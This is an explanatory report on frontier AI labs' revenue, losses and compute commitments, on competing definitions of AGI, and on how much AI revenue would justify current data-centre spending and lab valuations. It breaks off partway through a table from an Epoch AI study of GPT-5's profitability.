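# Do AI labs need AGI to justify their spending, and how does the need for revenue affect safety decisions?

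## What AI labs spend and earn, and what counts as AGI

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They sell access to their models by subscription or charge by usage. Their largest cost is compute, the chips and data centre capacity that the models run on, and they have signed contracts for far more of it than their current sales would pay for. Some investors argue that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could repay this spending. Others expect ordinary sales to grow fast enough. The dispute matters for safety because a company that needs money soon has a reason to release a model earlier, or test it for less time, than it otherwise would.

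Anthropic is the easiest lab to examine because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. US law requires a prospectus before such a sale, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. The company amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results, and again on 10 November.

### Revenue, training and inference

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

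Companies that grow this fast often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives a run rate of about $68 billion. This is a projection that assumes every quarter will match the last one, so it is too low for the coming year if the company keeps growing and too high if customers leave.

AI labs use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model, and a lab pays for it before the model earns any revenue. Inference runs the finished model each time a customer uses it, so its cost rises with sales. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which is mainly inference. If a customer pays $100 and the answers cost $40 to produce, the gross margin is 60%. The remaining $60 has to cover salaries, research and the training of the next model, so a lab with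 a good gross margin can still lose money if those costs are too high.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent roughly two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $9 billion, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) cites the company's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. The remaining 45% is not a gross margin, because the compute bill includes training as well as inference. Since the cost of committed capacity stays the same when sales fall, a drop in revenue would push the ratio back up.

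### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for capacity in future years, whether or not the company earns the revenue it expects. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later the total had risen to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest, about half the total, is due from 2031 to 2045. The stated total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

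Part of Anthropic's total commitment is minimum payments to three cloud companies: at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that it pays only as the suppliers deliver. Another large part is about $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that had not yet started. Anthropic itself spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) infers that other companies own the buildings and chips and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent, which means a failure at Anthropic would spread to them.

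Anthropic signs early because it has to arrange capacity years before it knows what customers will want. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity and would be unable to pay if it bought too much. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could still meet its obligations. How much this protects the company depends on how sound its forecasts are, and it has little history to base them on because it has grown more than tenfold in a year.

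Waiting to sign long-term compute contracts is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals.

### Why most of the loss cost no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Rijo's account of the filing, $72.4 billion of that loss was a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments. Anthropic therefore spent far less than the six dollars per dollar of revenue that the totals suggest.

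A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender puts in $100, and the shares it can claim rise in value to $300. The company now owes something worth $300, so it records a loss of $200, although it has paid out no cash. The loss grows as the company does better, until the notes turn into shares and the liability disappears. Anthropic's investors had valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, which helps explain why the notes had become so costly on paper.

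The operating loss is a better guide to the business because it compares revenue with the cost of running the company and leaves out changes in the value of financing. It was $693 million for the first half, with a loss of roughly $1.7 billion in the first quarter and a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer on AI, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half and calls the company profitable, which is generous given the operating loss. Part of the gap between the two figures is the $2.2 billion in stock that Anthropic paid its staff, which uses no cash but dilutes existing shareholders. Mowshowitz's larger point still holds, because Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held more than $131 billion of it.

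Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion is also easy to misread, because about $22.7 billion of it arose outside operations. The same filing disclosed a jump in computing costs and the $895 billion of commitments, but Anthropic's total operating expenses for the quarter, compute included, were $17.5 billion against $17.0 billion of revenue, which left an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan attributes most of the net loss to the rising value of the convertible notes.

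Compute costs help explain Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. The company attributed the loss to expensive short-term capacity and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

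The commitments are still risky. A lab that has used up little cash so far and whose largest leases have not begun has not yet had to pay the costs that worry its critics.

### OpenAI, and the labs with a rich parent

OpenAI is still a private company and has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from documents and remarks to investors that reached the press. Dina (2026) collects the third-quarter figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

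| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, before stock pay |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

"Adjusted" margins leave out stock pay and, in Anthropic's case, the donation charges. OpenAI's stock pay was $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Including it brings OpenAI's loss to about $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $0.6 billion. According to the same article, an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second, but its total loss still grew by $0.8 billion.

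Both firms sell some of their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, but they count those sales differently in the table's revenue row. If a cloud company sells $100 of model use and keeps $20, a lab that reports gross records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while a lab that reports net records $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* noted in June that this complicates direct comparison. Anthropic's lead in revenue is therefore smaller than the table suggests, but neither firm's published figures show by how much. The difference in accounting does not affect the gap in losses.

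OpenAI's figures also show that run rates can be hard to compare. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion, but the company told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue. Both figures can be right, because sales rose during the quarter and the $50 billion reflects sales at its end. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes the $50 billion as $20 billion short of what the company had told investors a month earlier. That earlier figure may have been a target for the end of the year, in which case the two are not comparable.

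There is no schedule of OpenAI's compute commitments like the one for Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in November 2025 of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and probably different things (a long-range ambition and a spending plan, respectively), and both are now old. Still, they place OpenAI's plans at or above the scale of Anthropic's, although OpenAI has less revenue and a much larger operating loss.

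Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can pay for chips out of the profits of its search and advertising business. If Gemini had a poor year, Alphabet's shareholders would complain, but the company could still pay its bills. Meta and Microsoft also fund their own model development from established businesses. xAI, the maker of Grok, is part of SpaceX, which has income from rocket launches and satellite internet but makes far less profit than Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, so investors and lenders must cover any costs that customer revenue does not.

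The two groups are not fully separate, because the rich companies have also invested in the independent ones. When Anthropic (2026) closed its share sale on 20 November, it sold a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. Google and Microsoft are also two of the three cloud companies to which Anthropic owes its minimum payments. They gain if Anthropic does well, and they lose as both suppliers and shareholders if it cannot pay.

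### What counts as AGI

Whether a lab "needs AGI" depends on what the term means, and the definitions in use differ in ways that change the answer.

Some definitions of AGI are based on ability. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult across most non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI would reach at least the 90th percentile. The paper also argues that a system should be judged by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. By that standard, a lab could have AGI without earning anything from it.

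Other people judge AGI by its economic effect. In a February 2025 interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones and proposed watching for the world economy to grow at 10% a year. By that measure, AGI would arrive well after the models that made it possible, because companies take time to reorganise their work around a new technology. Regulation, electricity supply or habit could also limit growth for years.

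One unusual definition of AGI is based on profit. OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had reached AGI, so both companies had a reason to agree on what the term meant. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the test required only the ability to generate these profits, OpenAI could in principle have met it before earning them.

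OpenAI and Microsoft have since removed most of that clause. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and they extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were still due to end once the panel confirmed AGI, but in April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

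The profit test defines AGI as a system that can make $100 billion, which makes it close to true by definition that only AGI can repay hundreds of billions of dollars. The test doesn't specify what the system must be able to do. It is also a poor measure of intelligence, since Alphabet made about $100 billion of profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. Defining AGI by ability instead leaves open whether the spending requires it. A narrower system, such as one that writes most of the world's software but cannot run a company or a legal case, might repay the spending.

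Anthropic's filings add another threshold, based on the speed of AI research. Its safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to them, has a provision for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In the November amendment, the company warned that it may imminently meet that definition. A model could pass this threshold while still falling short of people in many other kinds of work. Faster research also matters commercially. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, and notes Anthropic's statement that it would lose to its rivals without such self-improvement.

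### Three things "justify" can mean

People who disagree about whether the spending is justified are often applying different tests.

The most modest test is paying the bills, which means having the cash when each payment falls due. Anthropic passes for now. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and in November it raised a further $117.6 billion before fees from its share sale and the private placement. Its commitments over twelve months are $70.7 billion, and revenue will come in throughout. Later years are harder because payments on the published schedule average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, well above the present run rate of $68 billion. Growth could close that gap without AGI, and new investors could close it for a time. OpenAI, with an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion a quarter, already depends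 on new money.

Earning a return on capital is harder than paying the bills, which a company can do for years with new funding. Investors want their money back plus compensation for the risk and the wait. Anthropic has raised roughly $259 billion, counting the November sales. A 10% annual return on that sum would be about $26 billion in profit a year. At the third quarter's pace, its adjusted operating profit is about $10 billion a year, before deducting stock-based pay. Suppliers also have capital at stake. A data centre owner might earn a good return on a lease to a lab whose own shareholders never earn one. If the lab walked away from the building, its shareholders might earn a return while the owner did not. Estimates of how much revenue all these returns would require vary widely.

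A share valuation depends on what a buyer pays today and has little to do with what the company has spent. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reported that the offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. By 3 December the shares stood at about $119, according to *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a market note in the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻. (The note gives a total value of only $1.57 trillion, so it must be based on fewer shares than the earlier estimate.) EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, lower than its earlier target.

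If investors valued Anthropic at 25 times its yearly profit, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require $60 billion of profit a year, which is not much less than its current revenue run rate. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes", citing doubts about the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to defend its position. But a buyer doesn't have to think such profits are likely. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that AGI will make the company worth $15 trillion could pay $1.5 trillion for it today, ignoring the cost of waiting, even if they thought it would otherwise be worth nothing.

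## How much revenue the spending requires

David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known estimate of how much AI companies must sell to cover their spending. In June 2024, Cahn put it at $600 billion for one year's purchases of AI equipment. In October 2025, Cahn wrote that only AGI could justify the spending companies were then proposing. Redoing the arithmetic with newer figures gives different answers for equipment that companies have already bought, equipment they plan to buy, and the labs' share prices.

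### Cahn's estimates

David Cahn's *AI's $600B Question* (Sequoia Capital, 2024) starts with the yearly sales of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. Cahn doubles that figure to get the full cost of data centres, because chips make up about half of it and buildings, energy and backup generators make up the rest. The company that sells the computing also has to make money, so he assumes a 50% gross margin and doubles the figure again. Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year therefore imply $300 billion of data centre costs and $600 billion of required revenue.

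Cahn compared this with generous guesses that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each take in $10 billion a year from AI, and six other companies $5 billion each. Those guesses add up to $70 billion. Including a few more companies still left what Cahn called a $500 billion hole. OpenAI, which had most of the actual AI revenue, was taking in $3.4 billion a year.

The $600 billion is the revenue needed over the whole life of equipment bought in one year, while the $70 billion comes in every year, so the gap between them is not a yearly shortfall. If the equipment lasts five years, customers have to pay an average of $120 billion a year for it. The required revenue reaches $600 billion a year only if companies keep buying at the same rate, so that five years' worth of equipment is in use at once.

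Tomasz Tunguz, another venture investor, spreads the cost over five years. In his example, $431 billion of capital spending costs $86 billion in depreciation and $22 billion in interest each year, and covering both takes $180 billion of yearly revenue at a 60% margin. Over five years, that comes to about $2.09 of revenue per dollar spent, close to the $2.00 that Cahn's method gives, although the yearly figure looks much lower than Cahn's.

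Cahn has a stake in the argument because Sequoia funds start-ups that rent computing power, and the essay predicts that a glut of chips would help founders and hurt the investors who paid for the chips. The essay still gives two serious reasons why those investors could lose money. Many firms rent out similar chips by the hour, so competition can push the price down towards running costs, whereas a railway company may own the only track between two cities. Chips also lose value whenever Nvidia releases a better one.

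In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the sums AI data centres might require. Companies had begun to discuss data centres drawing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power, which would cost $5 trillion to $12.5 trillion at roughly $50 billion a gigawatt, a common estimate at the time. Progress in AI models seemed to be slowing when Cahn made the claim.

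The revenue figures in that essay are now out of date. Cahn cited run rates of $12 billion for ChatGPT and $5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI has since reported about $50 billion, and Anthropic's third quarter implies about $68 billion, so the total has grown about sevenfold in a year. In December 2025, Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted delays to data centres and AGI but faster adoption by users. By July 2026, Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026) conceded that AI coding had opened a clearer path to revenue, and it did not repeat the claim that only AGI would be enough. That update takes the $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026 and doubles it to $1.5 trillion. It puts the total since ChatGPT's launch at about $3 trillion.

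### What the equipment has to earn each year

Cahn's doubling leaves out two things that matter a good deal: how fast the equipment loses value and what return its owners expect. Economists combine them in a standard formula:

required gross profit per year = (rate of return + depreciation) × capital

Suppose a machine worth $100 loses $25 of its value in a year, and its owner wants a 15% return. The machine has to bring in $40 that year on top of its running costs.

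*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. With a forecast $755 billion for 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, the four-year total is $2.45 trillion. *The biggest bet in history* (Canary Institute, 2026) subtracts depreciation over that period, which leaves equipment worth $1.67 trillion. To cover 25% annual depreciation and a 15% annual return, that equipment has to earn about $667 billion a year.

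The essay also estimates $480 billion to $500 billion, assuming an 8% return and 15% depreciation. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Return | Depreciation | Capital left | Gross profit needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 25% | $1.67 trillion | $667 billion |
| 8% | 25% | $1.67 trillion | $551 billion |
| 15% | 15% | about $2.13 trillion | about $640 billion |
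| 8% | 15% | about $2.13 trillion | about $490 billion |

Slower depreciation alone barely reduces the revenue required. If chips keep their value for longer, more equipment remains in use, and its owners expect a return on all of it. A calculation that holds capital at $1.67 trillion ignores this extra equipment, so it overstates the saving from slower depreciation, putting it at $167 billion a year, more than the saving from the lower return. The revenue required therefore depends most on the return that investors demand.

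A recent loan gives some idea of that return. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that funds linked to the investment firm Blackstone planned to put $9 billion into debt for Anthropic's chips at a yield above 10%. Lenders get paid before shareholders and usually accept a lower return, so 8% looks low for equipment that depends on a lab as a customer. Alphabet or Microsoft can raise money more cheaply, but their shareholders bear the same risk that the equipment will stand idle.

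### How much office work would pay for it

Businesses buy AI mostly to get more work done for the same wages, so wages can be used to estimate how much AI could earn. The Canary Institute estimates that current AI could help with work that accounts for $8.46 trillion a year in US wages, 59% of the total. It assumes that AI sellers keep a third of what their customers save. On that assumption, AI would have to raise productivity across all that work by about 24% to bring in $667 billion in revenue. Replacing every US software engineer would bring in only $150 billion, a third of the roughly $450 billion they earn a year.

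The essay's figures don't support its conclusion that the five companies must believe AGI is coming soon, because they have American employers paying the whole bill, though the companies sell worldwide. World output is about $120 trillion a year, according to Fortune (2026). If workers receive about half of that, wages worldwide total around $60 trillion. If a third of those wages pay for office work, a cautious share compared with the essay's 59% for the United States, office wages worldwide come to $20 trillion a year.

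The essay's sum is also too low in one respect, because it covers only the gross profit of the companies that own the equipment. Customers must also pay for running costs and the labs' own expenses. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, reports in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026) that Anthropic's compute costs had fallen to 48% of its quarterly revenue. If about half of each customer's dollar reaches the equipment owners as gross profit, as in Cahn's method, the required revenue is about double the required gross profit.

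The table below applies these assumptions to the equipment in place at three dates. The 2031 row is based on a Goldman Sachs projection that annual AI capital spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion, and on the assumption that it rises steadily to that level by 2031. The last two columns give the share of today's office wages that AI would have to save.

| End of year | Capital left | Gross profit needed | Revenue needed | Office wages saved | With 8% return, 15% depreciation |
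| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | $405 billion | $810 billion | 12% | 8% |
| 2027 | $1.67 trillion | $667 billion | $1.3 trillion | 20% | 15% |
| 2031 | $3.7 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $3.0 trillion | 45% | 34% |

The assumption that sellers keep a third of the savings is the weakest one here. If they kept only a tenth, the equipment in place at the end of 2026 would require AI to save 40% of office wages, and the 2031 equipment would require more than 100%. The Canary Institute considers a third generous. It cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. But Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on investment. Most of what AI customers pay covers chips, electricity and that normal return, so the 2.2% is a poor guide to how much revenue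 sellers can collect.

Competition is the more serious threat to the one-third share. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about a twentieth as much as frontier models and trail them by about eight months, by the essay's estimate. A customer who switches to an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, so the switch hurts the lab more than the data centre owner. But it hurts both if the cheaper model also needs less computing.

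### Equipment that already exists

The first row of the table overstates the cost of AI because the five companies also buy warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers. They spent $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. Subtracting that amount from each later year's spending reduces the surviving capital to about $0.7 trillion and the revenue needed to about $560 billion. With an 8% return and 15% depreciation, the revenue needed falls to about $360 billion. Including the smaller firms that Wachter and Wachter leave out would raise these figures slightly, by adding about $38 billion of spending in 2025.

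OpenAI and Anthropic together have a run rate of about $118 billion, so AI revenue would have to reach three to seven times that level. Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn money from AI through cloud services, office software and advertising, which makes the true shortfall smaller. Sales at the two labs grew by almost half in the third quarter. At that pace they would triple in three quarters and reach seven times their current level in five. It will probably take longer. Damodaran notes that Anthropic's growth slowed as OpenAI gained customers, computing capacity ran short and some businesses moved to cheaper models.

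AI use also has room to grow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users in February. It put adoption at more than half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But many people use free versions, so a large number of users does not guarantee large sales.

Surveys of businesses give a better idea of what AI is worth to the customers who pay most. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 US executives. The average firm credited AI with a 1.8% rise in labour productivity in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. The table's first row requires savings of 12% of office wages, or about 4% of all wages. The executives' estimates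 are not far below that, but they come from managers who chose to buy AI and may want to see it work.

In the same survey, the median firm expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of the median revenue of $46 million. The average was higher, at $8.3 million or about 0.24% of average revenue, because a few very large firms spend far more than the rest. If wages take up a quarter of revenue, a 3% productivity gain is worth 0.75% of revenue, and the average firm would be spending about a third of its gain on AI. This is only a rough check on the one-third share, since some of the money goes to consultants and staff and the averages mix very different firms.

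The economist Daron Acemoglu is much more pessimistic. He estimated in 2024, in a figure Wachter and Wachter cite, that AI would raise total productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Applied to the whole world, that is worth about $840 billion a year. A third of it is $280 billion, too little to pay even for the equipment that exists now. Acemoglu assumed AI could do only a modest share of tasks at a worthwhile cost, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

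Existing equipment can therefore pay for itself without AGI. AI that saves a tenth of office work, mostly by helping people work faster, would fall well short of doing nearly all intellectual work. It also would not produce the 10% yearly growth in the world economy that Satya Nadella proposed as a test of AGI. It could still pass the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on.

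### Equipment that companies plan to buy

The spending planned for 2027 raises the required saving to between 15% and 20% of office wages. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest only when they expect to cover depreciation and a normal return. They calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive as it was before to justify the investment through 2027. In their model, a single jump of that size adds a total of 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030 and brings AI to 8% of the economy. Their more dramatic scenarios need further jumps, but the spending through 2027 does not depend on them.

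Their method measures what companies must believe to justify the spending, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecoms firms correctly predicted that internet traffic would grow, but many of their investors lost money on the cables. Spending in that boom peaked at about 1.5% of US output, compared with about 2.4% for AI spending in 2026.

Cahn's claim about AGI fits the plans for 2031 better. Those plans require AI to save between a third and nearly half of today's office wages, or somewhat less if wages rise. AI could perhaps do this without qualifying as AGI, for instance by making every office worker much faster while people still made the decisions. But it would have to be useful across law, finance, administration and engineering, and reliable enough to need little checking. A system like that would come close to meeting several definitions of AGI based on ability, including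 OpenAI's, which refers to "most economically valuable work".

The Goldman Sachs projection is based on analysts' estimates of Nvidia's future sales, not on a forecast of demand for AI. If revenue disappoints, companies can buy fewer chips in 2029 and 2030 than projected, although a lab that has signed a long contract cannot easily get out of it. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments largely pay for this kind of equipment, so adding them to the table would count the same cost twice.

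### What the labs' valuations require

Labs may need more revenue to justify their valuations than to cover the cost of their equipment, because their shareholders also expect a return. Investors invested at valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, assumes that revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years and calculates the rate at which the present value of all future free cash flow would equal each valuation. Free cash flow is what remains of revenue after operating costs, tax and investment.

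Investors discount future cash to work out what it is worth today. If they want a 15% annual return, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $25 now, or about $39 if they want 10%.

In Peterson's main case, investors want a 15% return, and free cash flow rises from −10% of revenue to 25%. The two labs need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. If investors want only 10% and the free cash flow margin rises to 40%, the labs need $733 billion. Lowering only the return to 10% reduces the main figure to $1.21 trillion, while raising only the final margin to 40% reduces it to $1.68 trillion, so the return matters more here too. About three quarters of the value in the main case comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year. The labs would have to grow very fast for a decade and then hold off competitors for many more years.

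Peterson compares these sums with three possible totals for the world's spending on AI software and services in 2036. Peterson also recalculates the required revenue using later valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which raise it to $5.37 trillion in the main case and $1.41 trillion in the easier one. The table shows what share of the world's AI spending the two labs would need.

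| AI spending in 2036 | Spring valuations, main case | Spring valuations, easier case | Later valuations, main case | Later valuations, easier case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 trillion | 140% | 37% | 269% | 71% |
| $5 trillion | 56% | 15% | 107% | 28% |
| $10 trillion | 28% | 7% | 54% | 14% |

A share above 100% is impossible without income from elsewhere. Even 54% would be hard to win with Google, Meta and the Chinese labs competing for the same customers.

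The later valuations are close to today's. Anthropic ended its first day of trading at $97.17 a share, worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the early December price of $119, the same shares are worth about $2.1 trillion. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the combined total is about the same as in Peterson's test. Some sources count fewer shares. FutureSearch (2026) puts Anthropic's first-day value at $1.28 trillion, and on that basis the company would need roughly a quarter less revenue.

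The investment research firm New Constructs was more pessimistic. It calculated that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue and $358 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, 吕 reports. That profit is twice what Nvidia made over the past year, and the revenue is 1.4 times the combined sales of seven of the largest technology companies. The revenue figure is so high largely because the calculation implies a profit margin of only 10%. At a 25% margin, the same profit would require about $1.4 trillion of revenue.

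In *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026), New Constructs doubts that Anthropic can ever make a profit from selling AI output, because prices are falling. An index of what customers pay for that output fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.96 in early October. Anthropic's third-quarter results, published later, count against this view. The company had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in a quarter when the index was falling, so either its costs per unit of output must have fallen too, or its own prices must have held up better than the market's.

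At the usual multiples for large Nasdaq companies, a $2 trillion Anthropic would need $59 billion to $79 billion of yearly profit, according to Fortune (2026). That range applies to a company already earning the profit. Anthropic's shareholders may have to wait years for it, and the longer they wait, the more the company must eventually earn to justify that valuation.

The labs could not reach any of Peterson's totals through subscriptions alone. OpenAI had more than 50 million paying consumers and 9 million paying business users in February 2026. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumers and 100 million business users would bring in $52.8 billion a year. At the spring valuation, OpenAI would still need $295 billion in the easier case, or $1.27 trillion in the main one, from customers who pay by usage. Most of that would have to come from AI that does long stretches of work on its own.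 Other income, such as advertising or a share in new drugs, might help, but a services business as large as the consulting firm Accenture would supply only about 3% of the cash each lab needs in the main case.

If AI sellers keep a third of their customers' savings and office wages grow by 5% a year, the two labs can justify today's valuations only if they save customers about 13% of the world's office wages by 2036 in the easier case, and about half in the main case. The easier case doesn't need AGI. The main case is close to what Damodaran describes in remarks reported by The Decoder. He says AI would have to replace whole jobs, and half of white-collar workers would lose theirs. Anthropic itself was preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, about half of all the wages in the world, Fortune reported in August.

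So far Anthropic is ahead of the path that its spring valuation required. In Peterson's main case, Anthropic's revenue grows by 41% a year and reaches an annual rate of about $100 billion in mid-2028. The company's forecast for that year, on which its bankers and investors relied, is $190 billion to $200 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Even if Anthropic met that forecast, the valuation would require eight more years of growth, with revenue rising each year by more than the company's entire present revenue.

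## Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

Investors who value the labs this highly assume that the labs will eventually earn more from their models than they spend on building new ones. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both suggested that individual models already earn back their development costs, and that their companies lose money only because each is already building a much larger successor. If so, a lab could become profitable without AGI by holding its spending steady. That doesn't work if customers leave before a model has earned back its cost, because the lab then has to keep paying for new models just to maintain its existing revenue.

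### A profitable model at an unprofitable company

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei in early 2026 how AI labs would make a profit. Amodei answered with illustrative numbers. A lab spends $1 billion training a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion after its training cost. That same year, the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so it takes in $4 billion, pays out $11 billion, and its accounts show a loss of $7 billion.

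The profits in this example depend on revenue keeping up with training costs. If the $10 billion model earns as much relative to its training cost as the old one did, it will bring in $40 billion. After $10 billion for training and $10 billion for running it, the lab makes a $20 billion profit. If revenue only triples, to $12 billion, a 75% gross margin leaves $9 billion, which is $1 billion less than the model cost to train. Because each model costs more to train than the last, one failure can lose a lab more than it made on all its earlier successes.

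### Epoch AI's test on GPT-5

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends and has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue or costs for single models, so the study covers everything the company sold in those four months, including older models.

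| Item | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, 7 August to 11 December | $6.1 billion | Just over $1 billion a month in July, rising steadily to $1.7 billion in December |
| Inference | $4.3 billion | A share of the year's $8.8 billion, in proportion to revenue, plus other computing costs |
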